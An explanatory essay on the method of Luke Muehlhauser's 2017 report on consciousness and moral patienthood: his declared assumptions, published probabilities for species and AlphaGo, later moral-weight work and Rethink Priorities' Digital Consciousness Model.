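# Stating intuitions and probabilities openly: the method of Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood

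## The 2017 report and the practice of reasoning transparency

Luke Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* is a study of which animals, and which other beings and systems, are conscious and so may matter morally. Muehlhauser wrote it as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The report is about 140,000 words long, with some 20,000 in the main argument and the rest in appendices and footnotes. Philosophers and animal scientists had already studied much of the subject, but Muehlhauser's way of presenting it is unusual. He lists his assumptions at the start, reports his moral intuitions about particular cases, and ends with numerical probabilities that he calls "made-up".

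### A grantmaker's question

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017, the month the report appeared. It chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and still does under its new name, Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Importance means how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, so a funder has to decide who counts as an individual. Muehlhauser gives the example of a sum that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. To compare these options, a funder needs to know whether trout and pigs matter morally at all, and also needs a view on moral weight, meaning how much the interests of one such being count relative to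 those of another. Muehlhauser left moral weight for later work.

In a public question session in June 2017, Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had been "on the fence" about fish welfare before he began his investigation. His early findings led it towards looking for grants in the area, mainly because he could find no good reason to treat fish very differently from chickens. By the time of the session, the organisation had recommended more than $1 million for fish welfare. He warned that a later study of moral weight could still undermine that decision.

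Experts disagreed about which evidence was relevant to consciousness. For an earlier report on behavioural treatments for insomnia, Muehlhauser had known to look for randomised controlled trials that measure sleep. For consciousness, he writes, "we barely even know which kinds of evidence are relevant", apart from what humans say about their own experience. He therefore read about animal behaviour, comparative anatomy, neurology and philosophy, and told his readers that he was not an expert in any of them. The work took more than 800 hours.

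### The terms

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Philosophers also say that such a being has "moral status". *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an animal as having moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering "on account of this animal itself". Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it may make people cruel to one another. That reason would not be enough to give animals moral status, because it concerns only humans.

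Philosophers have proposed many criteria for moral patienthood, including rational agency, the capacity for pleasure and pain, and membership of the human species. Muehlhauser investigated only phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. He chose this criterion because he thought it was perhaps the most widely endorsed, and the one he felt most sure of in his own values. Being awake or responding to one's surroundings is not enough to make a being conscious in this sense.

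For a fuller definition, Muehlhauser turned to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's paper *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. Schwitzgebel argues that the usual kinds of definition fail for phenomenal consciousness. Breaking the concept into parts begs the question against anyone who doubts that it has parts. Defining it by what it does fails because people disagree about what it does, and near-synonyms such as "qualia" are disputed in the same way. Schwitzgebel instead defines it by example, as one might teach the word "furniture" by pointing to tables and chairs and ruling out doors and sinks. His positive examples include the taste of a drink, a tune imagined in the head, sudden fear on the road, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, and a person's readiness to answer "twenty-four"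 to "six times four" before anyone asks. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that all the positive examples share and the negative ones lack.

This leaves open whether a snail has experiences, which suits an inquiry into which kinds of beings and systems are conscious (Muehlhauser's "distribution question"). He made one amendment, asking only that the "least-contested" negative examples plausibly lack the feature, because other apparent negative examples may involve experience. As a teenager, for example, he would sometimes twist an ankle during a game and feel the pain only seconds later. What his nervous system did in those seconds seems to be a negative example, but some part of his brain may have had an experience that "he" could not access.

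A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Calibration is how closely a person's credences match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 70% turn out to be true. Muehlhauser reports that after training he seemed well calibrated on trivia questions, but that he had no systematic evidence that he was well calibrated on anything else.

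### A report that does not argue for its conclusions

Muehlhauser set himself five goals, which he calls modest:

- to survey the types of evidence and argument that people have brought to the distribution question
- to describe a few examples of each type
- to report the intuitions and conclusions he came away with
- to give some indication of why he has them
- to list research projects that might make progress

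Muehlhauser adds that his goal "cannot be to argue for my conclusions" as a specialist would in a monograph. He wanted to see whether he could convince himself, and even that was hard, so he did not expect to convince career researchers of anything surprising.

Schwitzgebel's paper, by contrast, is an ordinary piece of philosophy. It argues against Keith Frankish, who denies that phenomenal consciousness exists, and defends the thesis that one can accept phenomenal consciousness without dubious metaphysics. It gives reasons and answers objections, so a reader can judge the reasoning without knowing how confident Schwitzgebel is or what he believed the year before. Such facts make up much of Muehlhauser's report. It records what one careful non-specialist concluded after looking at a great deal of material, and how far to follow him depends on whether he looked fairly and what views he started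 with. A drawback is that critics have less to refute. For sustained argument on the question, Muehlhauser refers readers to a 2016 book by the philosopher Michael Tye, though he often disagrees with it.

### Four assumptions, declared in advance

Muehlhauser found many claims in the literature on consciousness hard to interpret because they rested on unstated assumptions. He therefore states four of his own assumptions. He does not defend them, but points to the debates about them.

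Muehlhauser is "quite confident" of both physicalism, the view that physical processes will turn out to explain consciousness fully, and functionalism, the view that anything that carries out the right kind of information processing is conscious, whatever it is made of. He thinks these views probably make little difference to his conclusions, except that they rule out some common arguments for radical panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. That seems fair for animals, which all process information with living cells, but less so for machines, because a reader who thinks consciousness requires living tissue would exclude every computer program.

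Illusionism, as Muehlhauser uses the word, says that some features that seem central to experience are illusions, and that science has to explain why they seem real. It does not deny that people have experiences. He compares these illusions to the blind spot. Each eye has a patch with no receptors, yet the visual field looks continuous, and the task is to explain why it looks that way. He is quite confident of illusionism, at least for humans, but unsure whether it implies much about which beings are conscious. His later remarks suggest that it might. He observes that most illusionist theories so far make consciousness rather complex, and that the more complex it is, the fewer beings should have it. Someone who rejects illusionism may therefore have a reason to think consciousness is more widespread than Muehlhauser does.

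The last assumption, fuzziness, is that no sharp line separates conscious beings from the rest, or conscious from unconscious processes within one being. Muehlhauser is only moderately confident in this assumption. If it is true, the distribution question is "difficult even to formulate", because asking whether a crab is conscious may be like asking whether a reptile has gumption, a comparison from Daniel Dennett.

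These positions are contested. Muehlhauser cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 56.5% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 27.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and he concedes that illusionism is a minority view. He is equally open about his ethics. By a "moral judgment" he means a guess at what he would value if he were better informed, a definition that does not commit him to objective moral facts. In the question session, one participant asked why a grantmaker should rely on such a specific theory when it could survey many views. Muehlhauser answered that a year spent writing up the best case for his theory would probably not convince the questioner, or thoroughly convince himself. He also said that the colleagues who made the farm animal grants disagreed substantially with some of his moral intuitions and did not base their decisions on those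 intuitions alone.

Muehlhauser's most useful disclosure is that he held all four assumptions before he began. He then studied the arguments on both sides and came away more convinced. He writes that the arguments for his views may be better, or that he may be as prone as nearly everyone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. He asks readers to remember this when they decide how far to change their own minds. He did take a real precaution by spending dozens of hours revising the report in response to comments from David Chalmers, whose position is about as far from his as any. Chalmers was the only long-established consciousness expert to give him extensive comments. Still, his increased confidence is probably very weak evidence for the four views.

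### Turning the habits into advice

On 1 December 2017, Open Philanthropy published a guide called *Reasoning Transparency*, in which Muehlhauser (2017) turned habits like these into advice for anyone who writes up research. He starts from a reader's question about any analysis, "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, the reader needs to know how the author did the research, what shortcuts the author took, and how sure the author is of each claim. Scientific papers partly meet this need with methods sections and shared data, but their authors seldom say how confident they are and often cite whole books without a page number.

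Muehlhauser has three main recommendations. Authors should open with a summary of the key takeaways, linked to the sections that support them. They should show which considerations matter most to those takeaways, which he admits he failed to do in an earlier report on carbohydrates and obesity. For each major claim, they should indicate how confident they are and what support they have.

A writer can express confidence about a side issue with words like "plausible" or "seems likely", although different readers understand such words differently. For a central claim, a number may be worth the effort. One of Muehlhauser's examples is his own forecast of the years until high-level machine intelligence, which he gave as a 70% confidence interval of 10 to 120 years and labelled unstable. Another comes from his colleague David Roodman, who used a statistical model to estimate the chance of an extreme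 solar storm at 0.70% per decade, with a 95% interval from 0 to 11.6%. Readers need the note on where each interval came from to know that the first is a personal judgment and the second is the output of a model.

That is why Muehlhauser also wants authors to say what kind of support they have. His list starts with a separate detailed analysis by the same author and careful examination of studies the author is qualified to assess. It then moves to quick skimming and expert opinion that the author cannot easily evaluate, and then to "a vague impression" from reading and conversation. The list also includes a source the author has forgotten but remembers trusting.

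A claim from his insomnia review, slightly reworded, shows what the advice changes:

1. About 70 systematic reviews cover behavioural treatments for insomnia.
2. I found about 70 systematic reviews, and I think that is nearly all of them.
3. I found about 70 systematic reviews. I am 70% confident that I missed fewer than five that appeared online before October 2015 and included at least five randomised trials of insomnia treatments.

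The bare statement leaves a reader guessing whether the figure comes from a search or from someone else's paper. "I found" or "I think" makes that clear in two words. Other people can check the longest version, which Muehlhauser kept for a footnote, by looking for five missing reviews. A long run of such statements would show how well calibrated he is, but a claim that trout are conscious can't be checked in a comparable way.

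All this takes time, and Muehlhauser does not want most authors to be as transparent as possible. His extreme example is GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides insecticide-treated bed nets. The review has 125 endnotes, with a source or a reason for nearly every substantive claim, archived copies of most sources, and a list of open questions. He judges this level of detail "probably more costly than it's worth for most analysts". Open Philanthropy had already reached a similar view of its own work. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, reported that two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. He thought near-complete disclosure made sense for GiveWell because it exists to make recommendations to the public.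 Muehlhauser recommends quicker methods, such as writing "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim. This takes a second and lets readers know that the author hasn't verified the claim, which a row of citations might hide.

When the Effective Altruism Forum republished Muehlhauser's guide, one commenter objected that an author's stated confidence gives readers no reason to trust the author, and that people who doubt a claim should examine the evidence themselves. Another thought the style suited analytic questions better than whole worldviews. The first commenter is right about trust, but Muehlhauser had not asked for it. He says of one of his footnoted predictions that readers need not assume he is well calibrated, and that he included it to make clear what he is claiming and what support he has for it.

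## How the report states moral intuitions and arrives at probabilities

To decide whether trout matter morally, Muehlhauser estimates both how likely trout are to be conscious and which kinds of consciousness he cares about. The main text of the report gives probabilities of consciousness for several species, and an appendix gives his moral judgments about particular cases.

### Moral judgments as forecasts

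Muehlhauser treats a moral judgment as a forecast of what he would value if he were better informed. He imagines a large population of copies of himself learning many true facts, considering many moral arguments and going through various other experiences, and he predicts what they would then jointly advise him to value. He makes the scene this concrete so that he will treat the question as real forecasting, as he would in a prediction market, rather than make up whatever story feels nice or makes him look good.

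The appendix describes an "extreme effort" version of the procedure. Muehlhauser's current intuitions are evidence about what the copies would advise, but he trusts some more than others because he thinks errors produce part of what he feels, such as an inborn disgust at spiders. He asks how he would feel about a practice if he had grown up where it was common, or in another century, or with a greater tendency to depression. He also looks at how people's values, including his own, have changed as they learned more, though he warns that other causes may explain much of the change.

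He can check some of his forecasts, such as what he will think about a case in two months. Such a check can reveal that a judgment is unstable, but it can't show that a stable judgment is right, because nobody will ever run the population of copies.

Muehlhauser says he very rarely goes through the whole procedure and did not do so for the cases in the appendix, where he took only the few steps that seemed likely to improve each answer quickly. He also doubts that all his readers would arrive at the same values even if they followed a sensible version of the process, so he presents the verdicts as his own.

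### Injuries and goals without feelings

Muehlhauser also uses the teenage ankle injuries that he felt only after about five seconds as a moral test case. He suspects that a video would show him favouring the ankle before he felt any pain, because his nervous system had already detected the damage (nociception) and changed how he moved. He does not think he cares about what happened in those seconds, but he does care about the pain that followed and his sadness at sitting out the rest of the game. If nociception in fish is always like those first few seconds, he is not sure he cares about it.

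He then imagines being conscious without anything feeling good or bad. People with pain asymbolia report something like this about pain, which they notice but do not mind. In the imagined case, he would still make plans and know whether they had worked, but he would not care either way. He is unsure, but guesses that such an existence would have no moral value.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers reached a different verdict on a similar case in a 1999 paper. His character Phenumb is conscious, speaks, and has goals, but feels no pleasure when he achieves them and no distress when he fails. Carruthers thinks Phenumb obviously deserves moral concern. Phenumb can say which projects matter most to him, and when one of them fails, something he valued has not come about. On this view, frustrating a desire is harmful almost entirely because it thwarts the agent, and only slightly because of how it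 feels.

Muehlhauser at first agreed with Carruthers. On reflection, he leans towards thinking that Phenumb is not a moral patient, at least not because of his consciousness, if he has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences at all. But Carruthers allows Phenumb to feel pain, so Muehlhauser is judging a more extreme case, and the two disagree less about the original Phenumb than it first appears.

Muehlhauser illustrates the extreme case with Joan, an imaginary chess player with auto-activation deficit. People with this real condition lose almost all motivation and emotion, usually after brain damage, yet many can answer questions or play a game when prompted. Joan can explain that taking the queen brings her closer to checkmate, but she feels nothing when she takes it. Muehlhauser adds that neither pain nor pleasure affects her and that she will never recover. Part of him wants to say that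 it is good for Joan to win, since she has goals and can talk about them, but he isn't sure he should endorse that impulse.

Carruthers attributes reactions like this to a limit of imagination. He argues that people sympathise by imagining the other's state, can only imagine states that feel like something, and then mistake this limit for a fact about what deserves sympathy. Muehlhauser quotes this explanation at length but does not answer it. Readers learn which way he changed his mind about Phenumb, but get little help in deciding whether to agree. The disagreement matters a lot because, if Carruthers is right, an animal could be a moral patient without being conscious, and a low probability of consciousness would do little to settle whether it was one.

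### Computer programs as test cases

Neuroscientists do not yet know which algorithms brains use, so Muehlhauser finds it hard to state his moral intuitions about a particular animal. Programs are easier to judge because he can read their code. His simplest example is a few lines long. It sets a variable called my_pain to zero, then repeatedly adds one and prints a sentence reporting its current pain level. Muehlhauser does not care about this program at all. Renaming the variable my_pleasure or "flibbertygibbets" makes no moral difference, since these words mean nothing to the computer.

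His longer exercise uses *MESH: Hero*, a puzzle game in which the player guides a hero across a grid of tiles to an exit. He once wrote code for extra objects in the game, so he has some idea of how it works. When a bomb goes off near an unshielded hero, the program removes the hero and puts a picture of a gravestone in its place. He thinks nothing bad has happened. One enemy, the Worm, compares its position with the hero's at each turn and moves a tile closer, which one could describe as having a goal. He does not count the Worm as a moral patient either. He then imagines adding features to the hero one at a time:

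1. **Planning.** The hero finds its own route by searching through possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does. He thinks it is not a moral patient.
2. **Partial sight.** The hero has information only about objects in its line of sight and must explore the rest. He asks the question again but gives no separate answer, though a later remark that none of the versions seems conscious to him covers this one.
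3. **Continuous movement.** Objects slide one pixel at a time instead of jumping between tiles, and each checks a "skin" ten pixels deep for collisions. He still thinks not.
4. **Nociception.** One in every hundred skin pixels becomes a damage detector. A collision there makes the hero move away at twice the normal speed, and a collision deeper inside kills it. His answer remains no.
5. **A health meter.** The hero starts with 1,000 points, loses one for each collision in the skin and five for each one deeper inside, and dies at zero. His answer is again no.
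6. **Signals to a "brain".** Each detector now sends a signal across the body to a block of 50 by 50 pixels in the head, and only this block can trigger the movement away. He does not think this version is conscious.

By the last step, the hero arguably meets several of the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used in a 2010 book to argue that fish are conscious. It has nociceptors, sends their signals to a brain, represents its surroundings, and keeps a crude model of its own condition. Muehlhauser guesses that Braithwaite would not call it conscious, and he says he isn't rebutting her, since the program misses details of her account. But if this is not what she means by "nociception" or "mental representation", he would like to know which program would qualify.

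He applies the same test to other theories. Carruthers holds that a being can suffer harm when it knows or believes that its desires have been frustrated. A programmer could give the hero a "desire" to reach the exit and have it store a record, labelled as a belief, whenever something blocks the way. Some followers of Kant base moral status on rational agency, and the planning hero works out means to an end. Muehlhauser expects proponents of all these theories to deny the hero moral status. They would then have to say what a "goal", a "belief" or "rational agency" requires beyond what the program has, and they could do so by pointing to code that does or does not qualify.

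As he continues the exercise in his head, he begins to worry about two kinds of program. The first is so complicated that he can no longer trace what it is doing, such as a large neural network that has learned the game from raw pixels over millions of attempts. It worries him only if its behaviour is also highly sophisticated. The second is a program he can trace that seems to capture the details of his own experience. He managed a very rough mental sketch of such a program, but he gives the idea little weight and does not use it elsewhere in the report.

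The exercise is better at exposing vague language than at showing what lacks consciousness. Someone who keeps adding small features may keep answering "no" out of habit, and Muehlhauser himself expects no sharp line at which the answer should change. Any mechanism may also look unconscious once a person understands each part. That would be a problem for Muehlhauser, because he believes a mechanism will explain human consciousness too. His rough sketch partly answers this, since in it he worries about a program he does understand, but readers cannot inspect that program. The verdicts are also hard to apply to fish, because nobody can yet trace what a fish's brain is doing.

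### The numbers came first

Muehlhauser found no satisfying theory of consciousness that he could apply to each species. He also considered consciousness-indicating features, which are behaviours or bodily features that may be evidence of consciousness. He concluded that studies of humans had not confidently identified any of them as necessary, sufficient or even strongly indicative. He therefore relied on intuition, informed by what he had read.

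A few months into the work, Muehlhauser began recording his own probabilities for several animals to track how his opinions changed. He did so six times, using an online form that started with two exercises to reduce anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to influence a later one. He also hoped that the average of several of his own guesses might be better than a single guess, as the average guess of a crowd often is, but he doubts that this worked very well. His numbers changed very little between July and October 2016. Either his intuitions were fairly steady or the exercises did not remove the anchor, and in both cases the stability of the numbers is little evidence that they were accurate.

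He then asked himself what had influenced the numbers and identified four factors. Evolutionary distance from humans and similarity to the human brain matter because humans are the one species he knows to be conscious, and human consciousness depends on the brain. Behavioural sophistication matters because he knows of many unconscious simple reflexes in humans but no unconscious long-term logical planning, and because more theories predict consciousness in an animal with both simple and sophisticated behaviour than in one with only simple behaviour. Processing power, which he measures by the number of neurons, matters because a brain that performs more kinds of computation is more likely to perform one that is conscious. He calls each factor very weak evidence and describes his ratings as quick, non-expert judgments.

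| Species | Time since last common ancestor with humans | Similarity to the human brain | Behavioural sophistication | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 6.7 million years | High | High | About 28 billion |
| Cows | 96.5 million years | Moderate to high | Low | About 10 billion |
| Chickens | 311.9 million years | Low to moderate | Low | About 221 million |
| Rainbow trout | 453.3 million years | Low | Low | About 12 million |
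| Common fruit flies | 796.6 million years | Very low | Very low | 120,000 |
| Gazami crabs | 796.6 million years | Very low | Very low | About 100,000 |

Several of the neuron counts are guesses. Muehlhauser estimated the trout figure from the relative brain masses of trout and chickens, using an assumption he calls unrealistic, and he used a lobster figure for crabs. He used no formula to combine the factors. After filling in the table, he reconsidered how much such weak evidence should count, and his probabilities "shifted around a bit".

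These are the probabilities he published, for normally functioning adults of each species and for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind, as it was in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol:

| | Conscious, as defined by example | Conscious in a way he intuitively cares about morally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | over 99% | over 99% | – |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% | 5 points |
| Cows | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
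| Chickens | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Common fruit flies | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% | 13 points |
| AlphaGo | under 5% | under 5% | – |

The probabilities in the moral column are higher for every animal except humans because the definition by example starts from human experience. Muehlhauser suspects that he will end up caring about a slightly broader range of states, including some that differ from the human examples. The adjustment is small for chimpanzees and cows but nearly triples the probability for crabs. The moral estimates for invertebrates therefore depend a good deal on an intuition about states that nobody has yet described.

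The two tables also show that the factors fit the probabilities only loosely. Chickens have about one forty-fifth as many neurons as cows and are much more distant relatives of humans, yet their probability is only five points lower. The probability falls by fifty points between trout and fruit flies. Muehlhauser says that his probabilities decline gradually, with no sharp drop among animals that have nervous systems. Species he did not list could fill the gap, but the published numbers do not show a gradual decline.

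Muehlhauser could largely trace what AlphaGo does and saw nothing that looked to him like consciousness. He still gave it a probability of being conscious above zero because many scholars hold views that seem to imply that it is.

### Why most of the numbers stay away from the extremes

Muehlhauser finds it hard to justify a probability of consciousness above 95% for any non-human species, or below 5% for an animal with at least a couple of orders of magnitude more neurons than *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302. He sets these limits because he thinks someone could make a "weakly plausible" case that even chimpanzees happen to lack the right organisation for consciousness, and another that a crab's 100,000 neurons are enough for it. He had not written out either case, but he lists doing so among the things he would still like to try.

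His distrust of published research also keeps his probabilities moderate. He cites a project in which researchers repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. He expects similar problems in research on animal behaviour, which often uses very small samples and poor controls. When he reads a book that assembles a large body of evidence for a theory of consciousness, he assumes that many of the studies would fail a close check. Because he distrusts the evidence, it moves him less from a starting point of around 50%, so his probability is lower for chimpanzees and higher for crabs than it would be if he trusted the evidence more.

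Muehlhauser guesses that most experts on animal consciousness would find his probabilities too low, except perhaps those for flies and crabs. He thinks this is because he is more uncertain than they are, and because people who doubt that animals are conscious seldom make a career of studying it. He distrusts the research on general grounds, since he had not examined most of the studies, and he notices that the same distrust applies to research on the reliability of research. He once tweeted excitedly about a paper in which none of 52 findings from observational studies held up in randomised trials, but later stopped trusting it when more systematic reviews found very different results.

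Broader considerations also affect Muehlhauser's probabilities, some lowering them and others raising them. He thinks people attribute human-like minds to animals far too readily. In one of his examples, from Daniel Dennett, researchers cover one of a rabbit's eyes and train the rabbit to fear something. When they move the patch to the other eye, the rabbit is no longer afraid. Muehlhauser infers that being a rabbit, if it is like anything, is probably not like being a human with less reasoning. On the other hand, researchers keep finding sophisticated behaviour in more species, including fish that infer their social rank from watching others. He suspects this trend would survive even if 60% of the findings that a sceptical specialist accepts failed to replicate.

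### Why he published them

Muehlhauser gives two reasons for stating probabilities that he cannot justify in any principled way. First, he already treats rocks, fish and humans differently, and he would accept some bets on the subject and refuse others, so his choices imply something like probabilities even if he never writes them down. Second, numbers make it easier for other people to disagree with him productively. If he had written only that fish are "probably" conscious, a critic could not tell whether he meant 55% or 95%.

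Muehlhauser says that he does not argue for his probabilities in the report, or for his other conclusions. He assumes that the evidence substantially affected the probabilities, but says he has only limited insight into why his brain produced these and not others. He thinks that arguing for any such set would take much more work. He is also unsure whether anyone should act on his probabilities.

Muehlhauser at first hoped to find a compelling reason to draw a line somewhere in the animal kingdom, below which the probability of consciousness could fall steeply. The line might, for example, separate animals with a cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from those without one. The only compelling reason he found for excluding an animal was that it had no nervous system at all, and during the first few months he raised his probabilities for a very wide range of animals. He describes this as a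 "negative" discovery because it came from the failure of arguments for excluding animals, not from new evidence that they are conscious.

Later, in January 2017, Muehlhauser looked into what he calls hidden qualia, experiences that may occur in a brain without the person being able to notice or report them. The philosopher Ned Block gives the example of G.K., a patient with a brain injury who, when shown objects on both sides, reported seeing only the one on the right. Yet when a face appeared on the left, a brain area involved in seeing faces responded almost as strongly as when G.K. did report seeing it. Block asks whether G.K. had an experience of the face that he did not know about. Muehlhauser explains that the main argument for consciousness being complex is that a lot of fairly elaborate processing in human brains seems to be unconscious. If some of it is conscious after all, consciousness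 may be simpler, and so more widespread, than he had supposed. He did not find the evidence conclusive, but he raised his probabilities a little because of it, especially those in the moral column.

### From probabilities to fish

The failure to find a line between species was also the main reason Open Philanthropy decided, before the report appeared, to look into grants for fish welfare. Muehlhauser adds that people harm and kill many more fish than chickens, and that some ways of helping fish looked fairly cheap.

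The decision therefore depended mainly on fish being about as likely to be conscious as chickens, whose welfare Open Philanthropy already saw a case for funding, and not much on whether 60% is the right number for trout. The comparison would still hold if Muehlhauser's numbers for both animals were too high or too low by a similar amount, but not if there were a good reason to think fish are much less likely to be conscious than birds.

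## Probability estimates in later research on animal and AI consciousness

Muehlhauser's 2017 probabilities helped Open Philanthropy compare fish with chickens, but they did not measure how much a trout's pain matters if trout do feel pain. Later researchers have worked on this question of moral weight, and others have tried to estimate the probability of consciousness more formally, for AI systems as well as animals. Some of this work cites Muehlhauser, while some resembles his without evidence that he influenced it.

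### Moral weight

Muehlhauser returned to the question in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018), a post on LessWrong. He called the post brainstorming and did not endorse its views. To simplify, he assumed that only the moment-by-moment character of experience matters morally. He then asked how much ten seconds of a typical trout's experience of an injury would matter compared with ten seconds of a typical human's experience of the same injury.

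An animal's moral weight may depend partly on the speed of its experience. Small animals react faster than large ones, so a hummingbird may have more moments of experience in a minute than a person does. If it has three times as many, a minute of its pleasure might count three times as much. Intensity may matter too. Muehlhauser guessed that he would endure about ten seconds of the worst pain he has ever felt to avoid two months of the faintest discomfort, which makes a second of the pain roughly 500,000 times as bad as a second of the discomfort. He also considered how unified an animal's experience is. Daniel Dennett gives most animals little moral weight partly because he thinks their experience is far less unified than a human's.

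Muehlhauser then wrote down 80% prediction intervals that someone with certain intuitions about these matters might arrive at, with a human as 1:

| Species | Plausible range of moral weight |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 0.001 to 2 |
| Pigs | 0.0005 to 3.5 |
| Cows | 0.0001 to 5 |
| Chickens | 0.00005 to 10 |
| Rainbow trout | 0.00001 to 13 |
| Fruit flies | 0.000001 to 20 |

The low ends allow for the possibility that experience is much fainter in simpler brains, and the high ends allow for the possibility that it is faster or more intense. For chickens, the top of the range is 200,000 times the bottom, so uncertainty about moral weight matters far more than whether their probability of consciousness is 70% or 80%.

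An interval this wide is also hard to use because the average weight depends on how the possible weights are distributed, and Muehlhauser did not choose between the distributions that fit the interval. Suppose someone multiplies a chicken's average weight by 80%, Muehlhauser's 2017 probability that chickens are conscious in a way he cares about. One chicken then counts as four humans if the possible weights lie symmetrically around the middle of the interval, about 2.4 if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and about 1,500 if they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail.

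He also warned readers tempted to multiply his numbers about "two-envelope effects". Suppose a chicken's pain is equally likely to matter ten times as much as a human's or a tenth as much. The chicken's expected weight is 5.05 if the human's is fixed at 1, but the human's is 5.05 if the chicken's is fixed at 1. The choice of unit therefore determines which one seems to matter about five times as much as the other.

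More than thirty later posts and comments link to the post, including one from August 2026. Two are major 2020 reports by Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that later estimated the moral importance of many species. One compares species' capacity for welfare, and the other examines whether time passes at different speeds for different animals, which is close to Muehlhauser's point about hummingbirds. The links show that Schukraft knew of the post, but not that he adopted its ranges. The post may also have reached people whom the 2017 report did not, since one LessWrong reader who had given up on the report, mostly because of its length, said the post had shifted their views.

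### Why the four factors do not suit software

The four factors behind Muehlhauser's probabilities mostly rise and fall together across the animals in his table, so weighting the factors differently would not change the order of the species much.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that most of his reasoning about animals did not inform his estimate for AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. AlphaGo shares no ancestors with humans, its artificial "neurons" resemble real ones only in a very abstract way, and its behaviour outside Go had essentially no sophistication. He relied mainly on being able to trace what the program was doing.

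Language models behave in sophisticated ways across many subjects, and their developers do not fully understand how they work inside. This makes them close to the sophisticated, untraceable programs that began to worry Muehlhauser in his puzzle-game exercise. They would score high on behaviour and zero on ancestry, and it is not obvious how to count their neurons. Any estimate of the probability that they are conscious therefore depends largely on how the person making it weights these factors.

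Sophisticated behaviour is also weaker evidence of consciousness in a language model than in an animal. A language model learns from a huge amount of writing by people who describe their experiences, so it would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it has experiences itself. If a behaviour is about equally likely either way, observing it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability that the model is conscious.

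### The Digital Consciousness Model

The most detailed attempt to deal with these problems comes from Rethink Priorities, which published it in January 2026 and has since revised it. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combine many views of consciousness instead of choosing one. They call the model an early proof of concept, but Moret and Percy, in the launch announcement, *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*, described it as "the first comprehensive scientific framework" for assessing the evidence.

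The paper does not cite Muehlhauser, but he interviewed its first author, Derek Shiller, then a software engineer, for the 2017 report (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Dr. Derek Shiller, January 24, 2017*, 2017). They discussed hidden qualia, which are possible experiences that go unnoticed. This possibility led Muehlhauser to raise his probabilities a little, but Shiller thought that accepting it implied little about whether rats, chickens or fish are conscious. The interview is evidence that Shiller contributed to Muehlhauser's thinking, but not that Muehlhauser influenced the model nine years later.

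The model has 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are established scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that consciousness arises when a system broadcasts selected information to its many specialised parts, and higher-order thought theory holds that it arises when a system represents its own mental states. Others are informal. On the Person-like stance, a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. On the Biological Analogy stance, it is more likely to be conscious if it resembles living organisms.

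Each stance treats some of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling, as evidence. Nobody can observe most of these features directly, so they are assessed through 206 more concrete indicators, such as whether the system is made of carbon compounds or can delay gratification. A middle level of 70 subfeatures keeps a large group of similar indicators from dominating. For example, if a system passes twenty tests of grammar and fails two of meaning, the grammar tests should not settle whether it understands language.

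Two ratings set the strength of each link. "Support" is how many times more common a feature is in conscious systems than in unconscious ones. "Demandingness" is how rarely unconscious systems have it. Each rating is chosen from a nine-point verbal scale and converted into a number, so that "strong" becomes 8 and "overwhelming" 50. After some adjustments, each pair of ratings gives two likelihood ratios, one for the feature's presence and one for its absence. Each ratio is the probability of that evidence if the system is conscious, divided by its probability if the system is not. A feature with overwhelming support and overwhelming demandingness has a ratio of 45 when present and about 0.1 when absent. One with strong support that is strongly undemanding has ratios of 1.1 and 0.14, so its presence is weak evidence of consciousness, while its absence is strong evidence against it.

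### One update, step by step

Every system starts with the same prior of one sixth. A simplified calculation for the higher-order thought stance, with one indicator and no subfeatures, shows how this prior is updated. The indicator, whether the system represents itself differently from how it represents other things, is evidence for self-modelling. Under this stance, self-modelling is rated as overwhelming in support and overwhelmingly demanding. The expert credence and the strength of the indicator are invented for the example.

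1. Experts give a 50% chance that the system has the indicator. The computer therefore treats it as present in half of its runs and as absent in the other half.
2. Before any evidence, the prior of one sixth implies a 16% chance that the system models itself. Suppose the indicator has strong support and is strongly demanding, which gives a ratio of 6.7 when it is present. The chance of self-modelling then rises to 57% in runs with the indicator and falls to 5% in runs without it.
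3. A prior of one sixth is odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of 9 to 1, so a system that certainly models itself has a 90% chance of being conscious. One that certainly does not has a 2% chance.
4. In runs with the indicator, the probability of consciousness is 0.57 × 0.90 + 0.43 × 0.02, or about 52%. In runs without it, the same sum gives about 7%.
5. The average over all runs is about 30%.

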